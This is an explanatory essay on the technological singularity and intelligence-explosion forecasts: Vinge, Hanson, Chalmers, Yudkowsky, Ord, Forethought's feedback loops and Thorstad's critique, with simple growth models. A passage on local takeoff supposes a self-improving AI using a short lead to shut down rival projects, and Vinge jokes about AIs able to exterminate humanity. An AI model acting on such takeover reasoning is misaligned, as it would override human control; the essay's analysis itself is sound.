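In February 2007 Vinge spoke to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. He believed that a singularity would make such long-term thinking impractical, so he described futures without one. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) supposes that nobody ever works out how to write the software for a thinking machine. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge had ranked this kind of failure as second most likely, behind a very sudden takeoff.

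An "Age of Failed Dreams" follows. Software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide the failures. Buyers lose interest in faster hardware because no one can exploit it, so manufacturers slow its development even though physics would allow further progress. In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes ask where the singularity is.

Vinge then sketched three possible histories of the next 50,000 years. He plotted the human population against the largest single source of power people could command. That source has grown from 0.3 kilowatts, about what a human body can supply, to 13 gigawatts from the biggest modern power plants.

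- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation and mutually assured destruction, or MAD. On one "bad afternoon" they fight the war, and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out.
- In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion. Education and communication make people wiser, and much longer healthy lives give them a personal stake in the distant future.
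- In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. Archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become heroes because they can retrieve lost tools.

Vinge thought the last of these three was the most probable. He also feared that the worst disasters might leave nobody to recover, so he called for self-sufficient settlements off Earth. But he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

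The Age of Failed Dreams now looks unlikely, because customers kept buying advanced chips to run AI even as launch prices rose. But two of the scenarios still describe real dangers, since nuclear war and environmental disaster do not depend on failed software.

### Does "smarter than us" mean "unpredictable"?

Vinge was willing to sketch 50,000 years of history without superhuman minds, but he said he had only analogies for the first month or two with them. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the singularity from 13 people. Vinge noticed that the commenters objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people elsewhere usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

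Hanson argued that any creature with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. A goldfish's failure to understand people would then be little evidence that people could not understand superhumans. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had also begun to find it plausible that a superhuman might have a conscious mind much like ours, with extraordinarily good intuition because of the vast amount of processing beneath it.

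Hanson found it hard to object to the milder wording, but later in the debate he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". His complaint is fair in that the milder claim no longer rules out predicting what follows. But the claim still gives forecasters a reason to trust a trend less when they extend it past the arrival of superhuman AI.

In a debate with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney tested the comparison between humans and insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it flees from large animals, which is sensible when people might catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. Insects' crude models of the world cover some of what matters to them, so people might likewise predict a few useful things about superhumans. But a cockroach has no idea that bait can be poisoned, and people too might miss the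 thing that kills them.

As far as anyone knows, physics also prevents any mind from sending a signal faster than light or computing without using energy. Vinge did not expect superhumans to calculate effectively with infinite numbers, and he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's examples of clearly stated goals that nobody could ever reach. He cautioned that some barriers we consider immovable may be our own misconceptions. Even if the barriers are real, they leave an enormous range of possible futures, and we cannot use them to predict which one a superhuman mind would choose.

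We can predict somewhat more from competition. Vinge used it to argue that governments could not prevent the singularity. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Superhuman minds that want the same energy and materials might face similar pressure, since those that fail to secure them would lose ground to those that do.

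That reasoning assumes that rivals remain separate. In a 1996 essay, Vinge imagined minds that join and split like companies and share what they know as bacteria share genes, so the losers of a contest live on as part of the winners. Competition would continue, but we could no longer assume that each mind would fight to preserve itself.

Economics has a similar strength and weakness. However clever a mind is, if its resources are limited it must still choose how to use them. In a later essay on the economics of the singularity, Hanson expected a break in history at least comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Vinge praised the essay's "spectacular insights", but thought the later part still became weird.

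Vinge did not hold consistently to the strong claim. He told the Long Now audience that AIs would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. When someone asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, "About four hours." In 1993 he also urged people to set the starting conditions for a kinder outcome, though he doubted they would know the right ones. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee something about the effects.

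A mind more intelligent than ours can still be predictable in some respects. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can foresee who will win, because the player knows that the grandmaster wants to win. Vinge's claim is most convincing about what superhuman minds would want, especially if they could rewrite themselves or merge with one another.

### Did it happen in the nineteenth century?

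If a singularity is a change so great that nobody could foresee life after it, one may have happened already. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Hanson had invited to comment in 1998, argued this in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), calling the idea a "semi-crank pet notion". He said the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918.

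Shalizi found each of the usual features of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead. People's surroundings, habits of thought and social organization changed beyond recognition. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of humanity with machines. He identified the vast inhuman intelligence with markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a scale beyond any person and draw more and more of the world into themselves. He described them as "ceaselessly calculating", though he did not think they were intelligent in the way people are.

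The science fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar argument from family history. His mother's generation was born into a world of fire and horses and died in one connected by electronics, but he thought that we would die in the same world we were born into.

A defender of Vinge can answer that humans did all the inventing in the nineteenth century, whereas Vinge's singularity requires superhuman minds. In the debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge had already explained that he did not want to call the event just another technological "horizon" because the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier horizons. He expected the next change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A farmer from 1800 could have learned to use a telegraph, and the farmer's grandchildren ran the new industries, but no amount of schooling would enable a chimpanzee to do either.

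That reply works less well against Shalizi's point about markets and bureaucracies, because one of Vinge's own routes was a network that "wakes up" together with its users. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought a version of this had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, observed that reportedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies already make things too complex for a single mind. The defender can point out that these organizations still depend on people who think at human speed and communicate through speech and documents. Replacing them with much faster machines would change a great deal, but it would be harder to say exactly when a company had become a superhuman mind.

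Shalizi's example also shows that unforeseeable change does not by itself distinguish Vinge's singularity from earlier upheavals, so Vinge's defenders have to rely on the arrival of superhuman minds. Some nineteenth-century developments were also predictable. Nobody in 1800 could have described a telephone exchange, but a sensible observer could have predicted that armies would want the new machines and that running them would take a great deal of coal.

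## The intelligence explosion and the mathematics of self-improvement

In a short argument that Vinge repeated, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

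Chalmers explains why the process can repeat. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any that people can design, including itself. Its successor can do the same. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

Good's definition is more demanding than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry and diplomacy could start the process if it were good enough at designing AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) guessed that the threshold for starting it lies well above a program that only optimizes other programs, and well below a very fast machine with von Neumann's talent for computer science. Good also did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. Most later work on the intelligence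 explosion is about those two numbers.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers rewrote the argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a specific premise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

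1. Before long, people will create AI, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater prevents it.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a much slower singularity than Kurzweil or Vinge expected. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motives, as when people ban the research or a machine sees no advantage in building its own replacement. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater,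 because the argument would then show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

He thought motives were the most likely defeaters. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. The same competitive pressure made Vinge doubt that governments could prevent a singularity.

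Chalmers offered two arguments for the claim that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that no computer can match human thought, or that a machine that behaved intelligently would still lack a mind. Chalmers answered that the machine need not be a conventional computer. He also said that for this argument he would judge intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that produces superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

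Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses, and copying a brain more exactly would not make it more intelligent. But engineers can usually improve computer programs and learning algorithms soon after they first work. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks fairly safe if such systems reach human level.

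Most of the dispute is about the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

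Chalmers conceded that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. The comparison shows that extra ability can matter a great deal for one invention, but not that the gains would stay as large through dozens of generations of increasingly capable machines.

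The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. If intelligence rises by a constant percentage on one scale, it rises by a constant amount on a logarithmic version of the same scale. Chalmers therefore required a measure that roughly matches our ordinary judgements. He also showed that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to create more of itself and is linked to the abilities people care about. That link could be weak, in which case machines might become vastly better programmers without becoming much better at, for example, making peace.

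### What does reinvested intelligence return?

Yudkowsky thought the main question was how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

A chain reaction in a pile of uranium grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from splitting atoms appear after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both how much each round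 returns and how long a round takes.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round returns less than the one before, because the easy discoveries run out and every further gain takes exponentially more work. If the gain is the natural logarithm of the work, for example, a system that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units of performance, and reinvesting those raises the total only to 6.915. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", each round returns slightly more than was put in, as investment in the world economy has done for many decades, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are large and arrive quickly.

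He expected an explosion, partly because of human evolution. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as they had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, a much earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. That suggests intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve as it increased. Humans have also never been able to use discoveries such as farming, science and computers to speed up their own neurons, whereas an AI could use what it learned to rewrite its software or run on more chips.

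The evolutionary evidence has weaknesses, some of which Yudkowsky acknowledged. Natural selection for intelligence probably became stronger over the period, which would hide a rise in difficulty. A step that was easy for evolution may still be hard for engineers, though he thought that unlikely because evolution works so slowly and blindly. The fossil record is therefore fair evidence against a sudden rise in difficulty just below the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where evolution has produced no examples.

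### Yudkowsky and Hanson on who would take off

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed for years about whether one AI project would outpace the rest of the world or a whole economy of AIs would speed up together. Yudkowsky described the dispute in his paper and noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the account was fair.

Even if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, since China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, left chimpanzees far behind because useful new genes couldn't pass between the two species. Much of the disagreement is about whether improvements in one AI would spread to others, as inventions spread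 between countries, or stay with that AI, as genes stay within a species.

In the most local version of a takeoff, only a few projects compete. They keep their results secret, and their systems are so different that an improvement to one is useless to another. One system begins to improve itself and gains so much from each round that a seven-day lead is enough for it to shut down its rivals. In the most global version, many similar AIs trade improvements. A company earns more by selling a discovery to thousands of others than by keeping it. Companies that fall behind can catch up cheaply, so no single system gets far ahead.

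Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns. He imagined a simple trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. A rival would be unlikely to find it in that time, so the first discoverer would win regardless of how well ideas normally spread. He admitted the example was too extreme to be plausible. It also assumes enormous returns, which his opponents have no reason to grant.

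Yudkowsky's other reason was that AI projects used many incompatible methods. Hanson expected that variety to shrink as good methods emerged, and Yudkowsky gave this some weight because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their advances. The leading systems are now all large neural networks, which supports Hanson's prediction. That similarity makes it easier for companies to copy one another, but only if they can find out what their rivals have done.

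Hanson's alternative was more gradual, but he still predicted that the world economy would double in a month to a year once machines could do human work. Yudkowsky added that humans might not share in the growth, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain. Either forecast would count as a singularity by most of the definitions that futurists use.

### The basic model

The simplest model of accelerating AI considers only speed. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, noted in 1985 that computers were doubling in speed at regular intervals, and he asked what would happen once the engineers were computer programs. If human-level AIs need two years to double the speed of computers, the next doubling takes them only one year, because they are running on machines twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the infinite series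 of doublings is complete within four years.

Solomonoff's model leaves out the fact that discoveries may become harder. A slightly more general model includes it. Let A be the performance of AI, measured for example by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let I be the cumulative amount of research that has gone into improving it. Set both to 1 at the start, and suppose that

A = I^r.

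The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that twice the performance means research at twice the speed:

dI/dt = cA, where c is a constant.

For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of performance therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the result

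time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one.

If r is greater than 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling is quicker than the last, while if r is less than 1, each doubling is slower. The table shows how many months AI takes to reach various multiples of its starting performance, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Performance, as a multiple of the start | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
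|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| 8 | 26 | 36 | 84 |
| 16 | 31 | 48 | 180 |
| 32 | 34 | 60 | 372 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 120 | 12,276 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. These intervals add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, when performance in the model becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. AI still improves by the same amount every year, but a thousandfold improvement takes about a thousand years.

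The outcome depends heavily on r, and also on the assumption that research needs only AI labour. Critics dispute this assumption because experiments also require chips and time.

### What a ceiling changes

No real technology can improve forever. A simple way to include a limit is to multiply the growth of A by (1 − A/K), where K is the highest performance possible. This factor is close to 1 while A is small and falls to zero as A approaches K.

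With r = 2 and a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting performance, AI reaches half the ceiling after about 40 months and nine-tenths of it after about 42. The ceiling replaces the infinity at 41 months with a very steep climb that ends at almost the same date. With r = 1, reaching half the ceiling takes ten years.

A low ceiling makes much more difference. If AI can improve only tenfold, then with r = 2 it takes about 47 months to become nine times as good. Exponential growth without a ceiling, doubling every 12 months, takes 38 months. An explosion therefore requires a lot of room for improvement as well as high returns to research.

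### Why the length of each round matters

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines models of this kind, which usually set the growth of A proportional to some power of A (2 − 1/r in the basic model above). He points out that in such formulas all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but that this is a consequence of choosing a power. If A grows in proportion to A × log(A), its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A remains finite at every date. This is the double exponential growth favoured by Kurzweil, who thought a finite world could not contain infinite knowledge.

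Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each round of improvement takes. In the basic model, every improvement instantly speeds up the research that follows, but real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone is thirty metres from a loudspeaker, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to travel back to the microphone. In AI, each step can take months, because a company has to train a new system before using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time.

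If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so AI cannot reach infinite performance by that date, however large the improvements. Ord proved that a model with steps reaches infinity at a finite date only if performance rises without limit and the generation times add up to a finite period. Solomonoff's generation times of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the second condition. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. When the generation times do shrink fast enough, an improvement of just one unit per generation is sufficient.

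Whether the model reaches infinity is a poor test of whether AI would transform the world, though. Suppose that r is 2 as before, but AI can apply its research only every three months, when a new generation is ready. AI then no longer becomes infinitely good at 41 months. It is about 73 times as good as at the start after 42 months, nearly 800 times after 48 months, and more than a million billion times after five years, unless it has already reached a limit. The delay postpones a thousandfold improvement by less than a year.

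Ord expects both a minimum length for each generation of AI and a ceiling on AI's improvement. In the trajectory he finds plausible, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations become shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, and eventually levels off. The ceiling might be well below the limits of physics, because the limits of a particular kind of chip or algorithm, or a lack of training data, could hold AI back first. The mathematics does not support the assumption, made by some writers, that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to omniscience.

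These results make an intelligence explosion harder to recognize from data. If AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that, many people would conclude that it was heading for a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that growth would never reach infinity even if this pattern continued indefinitely. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future, so measurements from a limited period cannot prove that it will or won't, though they are still evidence. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times.

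The choice of measure can mislead too. The same chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual player rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a machine's errors is infinite once it stops making errors on a given kind of task. Ord thinks roughly the same is true of time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. An AI with an infinite time horizon on office work at a computer might still be bad at learning new things.

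Ord also observes that the basic model is really about the amount of labour rather than intelligence. If A is the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run, A can rise without the researchers becoming any cleverer. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something like a lower estimate of what could happen, since the same workers could also try to design more intelligent ones. But nobody has yet modelled the process Good described, in which each machine is more intelligent than its designer.

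### Three feedback loops

Some ways of making AI better involve much longer delays than others. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training data that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at the companies that design chips and chip-making machines, and better chips make AI more capable. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

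The table gives their rough figures. The fourth column shows the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating through that loop alone, ignoring obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how far the loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) before it reached physical limits.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
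|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new system | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to change factories and make the new chips | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | All labour in making chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can study their own staff doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice, and researchers have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production would come last, since it requires capable robots.

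The loops build on one another, so they could drive three kinds of explosion. In a software explosion, better software alone produces rapid progress on existing chips. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs more factories as well. The chance of accelerating progress rises from about 50 per cent for software alone to 75 per cent with chip technology and 90 per cent when production is added. The possible gain rises from 10^12 to 10^18 and then 10^23, or 10^32 if machines in space captured all the Sun's energy. If software alone doesn't produce an explosion, one may still come later and more slowly.

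### How fast and how large would a software explosion be?

The case for a software explosion is that research on AI software still yields large gains. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Epoch studied several kinds of AI software and found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted such figures for other kinds of progress and for research that depends on thinking alone, and estimated an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

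That range covers very different futures. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last, and a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years, against ten years for steady exponential growth. At r = 3.6, the basic model would reach infinity in about 30 months. At r = 0.4, the first three doublings would take 12, 34 and 96 months, and progress would soon become very slow. The evidence doesn't even establish whether r is above 1, which is consistent with the estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of acceleration.

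All these times shrink in proportion if the first doubling is shorter, as it might be if large numbers of AI researchers start work at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore count very fast progress as an intelligence explosion even if it never accelerates further. Ord similarly argues that progress could become dangerous without any change in the shape of the curve, because if AI research went ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

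Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and colleagues think the theoretical limit is a doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast, but they don't forecast that rate. They consider a takeoff within hours or days very unlikely, because training a new system takes about three months and the supply of chips is limited. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the takeoff model they cite produces a takeoff lasting months. This is evidence against the most sudden version of Yudkowsky's local takeoff, though a lead of a few months could still be decisive.

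The estimate of size is more speculative than the estimate of speed. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI as capable as a top human expert will take 10^29 calculations, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five factors of ten. They add another seven for software better than the brain's, with very wide uncertainty. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an advance about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. If that relationship held, twelve factors of ten from software alone could produce about four more such advances.

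The estimate of seven factors of ten beyond the brain is largely opinion. Davidson and Houlden used a similar limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates many possible explosions with different values for the uncertain quantities. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the two said they had asked various people how far efficiency might improve and then had others review the guesses. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. As the tenfold ceiling above showed, the height of the limit can matter as much as the returns to research.

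Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In a gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough to accelerate AI progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots build more chip factories. In a bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, but then its improvement slows, so further acceleration has to wait for better chips and more factories. In a rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster.

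The scenarios also bear on Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson. A software explosion needs only existing chips, most of which are in the United States, so one company or country with the best algorithms and the most chips might pull far ahead. An explosion that has to wait for new factories would involve the firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that make chips and chip-making machines, and probably also countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that can expand their industry quickly. No single project could run that process, and it would look much more like the gradual, widespread takeoff that Hanson expected.

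## The case against runaway self-improvement

Both the sudden and the gradual forecasts assume that gains in AI keep producing further gains. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for this assumption. He sets aside the older arguments about whether machines can think and accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that the growth needed for an intelligence explosion would follow.

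### The hypothesis Thorstad rejects

Thorstad's version of the hypothesis names a quantity, the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. It then claims that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

Thorstad uses simple figures to show how strong a claim the singularity hypothesis makes. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks such growth is so unusual that we should give the hypothesis a low probability until someone produces very strong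 evidence for it.

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condensed the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, where Thorstad argued with his critics. One reader asked what evidence would convince him, short of the event itself. Others disputed that accelerating growth is so unusual, since economic growth has sped up over history. Thorstad replied that the fastest sustained growth ever observed is exponential, and that economies have merely moved from slower to faster growth. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought that shift sounded very much like acceleration. World population is an awkward case for both sides because it followed a hyperbolic curve for a long time and then fell behind it.

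Weaker forecasts, including Chalmers's, could survive even if Thorstad is right. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version faces less compelling objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. A partial answer in Thorstad's paper is that if powerful AI arrives more slowly, rival projects have time to compete and society has time to react, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has more to explain.

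### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish early, and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

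In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research productivity falling everywhere they looked, across industries, products and individual firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in semiconductors has declined by about 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves what each researcher achieves about every ten years.

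Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth continued only because research effort rose fast enough to offset the decline in research productivity. This is a problem for Kurzweil because it suggests that his smooth trends depend on hiring ever more researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the trends should slow.

The figures are less damaging to the case for an intelligence explosion. In the basic model, each doubling takes more research than the last at any finite value of r, the returns to research, so we cannot infer whether r is above or below 1 from the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

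Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If cumulative research grew at about the same rate as yearly research, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research (r was about 5), and each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had also doubled each time density did, each doubling of density would have taken only a little more than half as long as the last.

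The number of researchers grew much more slowly than that, because a denser chip does not produce more chip engineers. Better AI software, by contrast, lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that automating research can increase how much each field benefits from progress in others.

None of this shows that r for AI software is above 1. Estimates for software are much lower than 5 and range from below 1 to above it. The chip industry also bought increasingly expensive equipment, so its progress did not come from its researchers alone.

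Thorstad does not regard diminishing returns as decisive. When the AI researcher Jaime Sevilla objected that growth can be hyperbolic despite them, Thorstad agreed that it can if the other growth assumptions are strong enough, but he wants an argument for those assumptions. He also points out that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so it remains when AI takes over the research from people. Defenders can accept this, provided that the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. They have to give up the idea that software progress can accelerate without better or more chips if r is below 1, while Thorstad has to give up his claim that even slightly diminishing returns, compounded over many rounds, would slow growth substantially if r stays well above 1 through many doublings.

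Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is also mainly about whether the returns last. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, was a comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that returns will remain high through a long series of improvements.

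Thorstad adds that the Turing example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he, but they did not design a computer. Chalmers had said that his argument could use some other ability in place of intelligence. Thorstad replies that if the ability is design, Turing may have been far better at it than an average person, and his machines may have had none of it. These criticisms succeed against the Turing example but do not show that the proportionality thesis is false, and later defenders rely on measurements of r instead.

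### Bostrom's argument from Moore's law

Bostrom describes a system's rate of improvement as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance." Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes.

Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to make more intelligent. Three are plausible: people could improve the first computer emulation of a brain, train AI on larger collections of text, or run it on better hardware. But Thorstad argues that none of these need produce a superintelligence. The other two are that one clever insight might be enough, and that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself quickly. He thinks these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

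Bostrom also had a numerical argument. Suppose a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while its designers' effort stays constant. The gain in each period is proportional to the capacity already reached, so each extra unit takes less effort than the last. If the system takes over the design work, and its effort rises in proportion to its capacity, growth becomes hyperbolic. Bostrom said the assumed doubling time roughly matched Moore's law and progress in software.

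Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since doubling chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom's account is wrong on this point, but correcting it changes less than one might expect. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so each additional transistor took far less research. If a machine's capacity were proportional to its number of transistors, and it did the research itself, growth would still be hyperbolic on the corrected figures.

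Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

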